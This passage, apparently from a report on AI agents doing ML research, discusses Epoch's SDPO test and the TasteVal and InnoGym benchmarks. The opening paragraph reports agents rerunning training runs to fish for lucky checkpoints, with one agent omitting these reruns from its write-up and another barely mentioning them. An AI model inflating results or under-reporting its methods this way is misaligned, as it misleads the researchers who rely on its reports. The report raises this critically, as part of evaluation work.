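Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If such runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points higher than a typical run, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. This is a problem for an agent's search as well as its honesty, because an agent that mistakes a lucky result for progress may keep building on a method that does not work.

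Epoch then ran newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. This resembles giving the coding agent the strategy and testing whether it can execute it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 a second attempt with the text of the paper. None of the models matched the original, so the agents had trouble with execution as well as discovery. However, the test covers only one invention, and another might have suited the agents better.

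### Choosing experiments efficiently

A second study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), has a much more favourable result. It measured how well models choose experiments when a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words, the agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts, each with 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the baseline.

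The main score compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same result. If a model takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, it scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

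This efficiency did not come from inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions:

| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way that no paper has |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component |
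| Invented | Contains a structural component that does not exist in the literature |

None of the agents' submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs. The better runs combined or modified existing methods more often than the weaker ones did. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. The tasks evidently reward skilful use of known techniques, and 40 hours on one GPU may leave little time for anything riskier.

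*InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 engineering and science tasks, scores the novelty of an agent's approach separately from its improvement over the best known solution. Some agents produced novel approaches that were too fragile to improve much on existing results.

The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are therefore compatible. Epoch asked for a method that the agent had never seen and compared it with one published success, chosen because it worked. TasteVal gives the model a defined problem, a quick and reliable score and a competent programmer, and measures how quickly it improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also noticed a weakness like the one Epoch found. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, while the strongest experts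 began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

Neither study shows how much of an agent's performance comes from training and how much from scaffolding. Epoch tested finished commercial models, which differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, as do the models in the ASPIRE comparison. TasteVal holds the coding agent constant and gives most models the same scaffold, so readers can attribute a difference in results to the model, but not to any one stage of its training.

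Jaffe and Sherburn varied the scaffold while keeping the model the same. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no change. In another test, they let Opus 4.8 write and run its own code instead of using a separate coding agent, and its efficiency hardly changed. Measuring what reinforcement learning contributes would require running the same model from before and after that training in each scaffold, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with their GPU routine.
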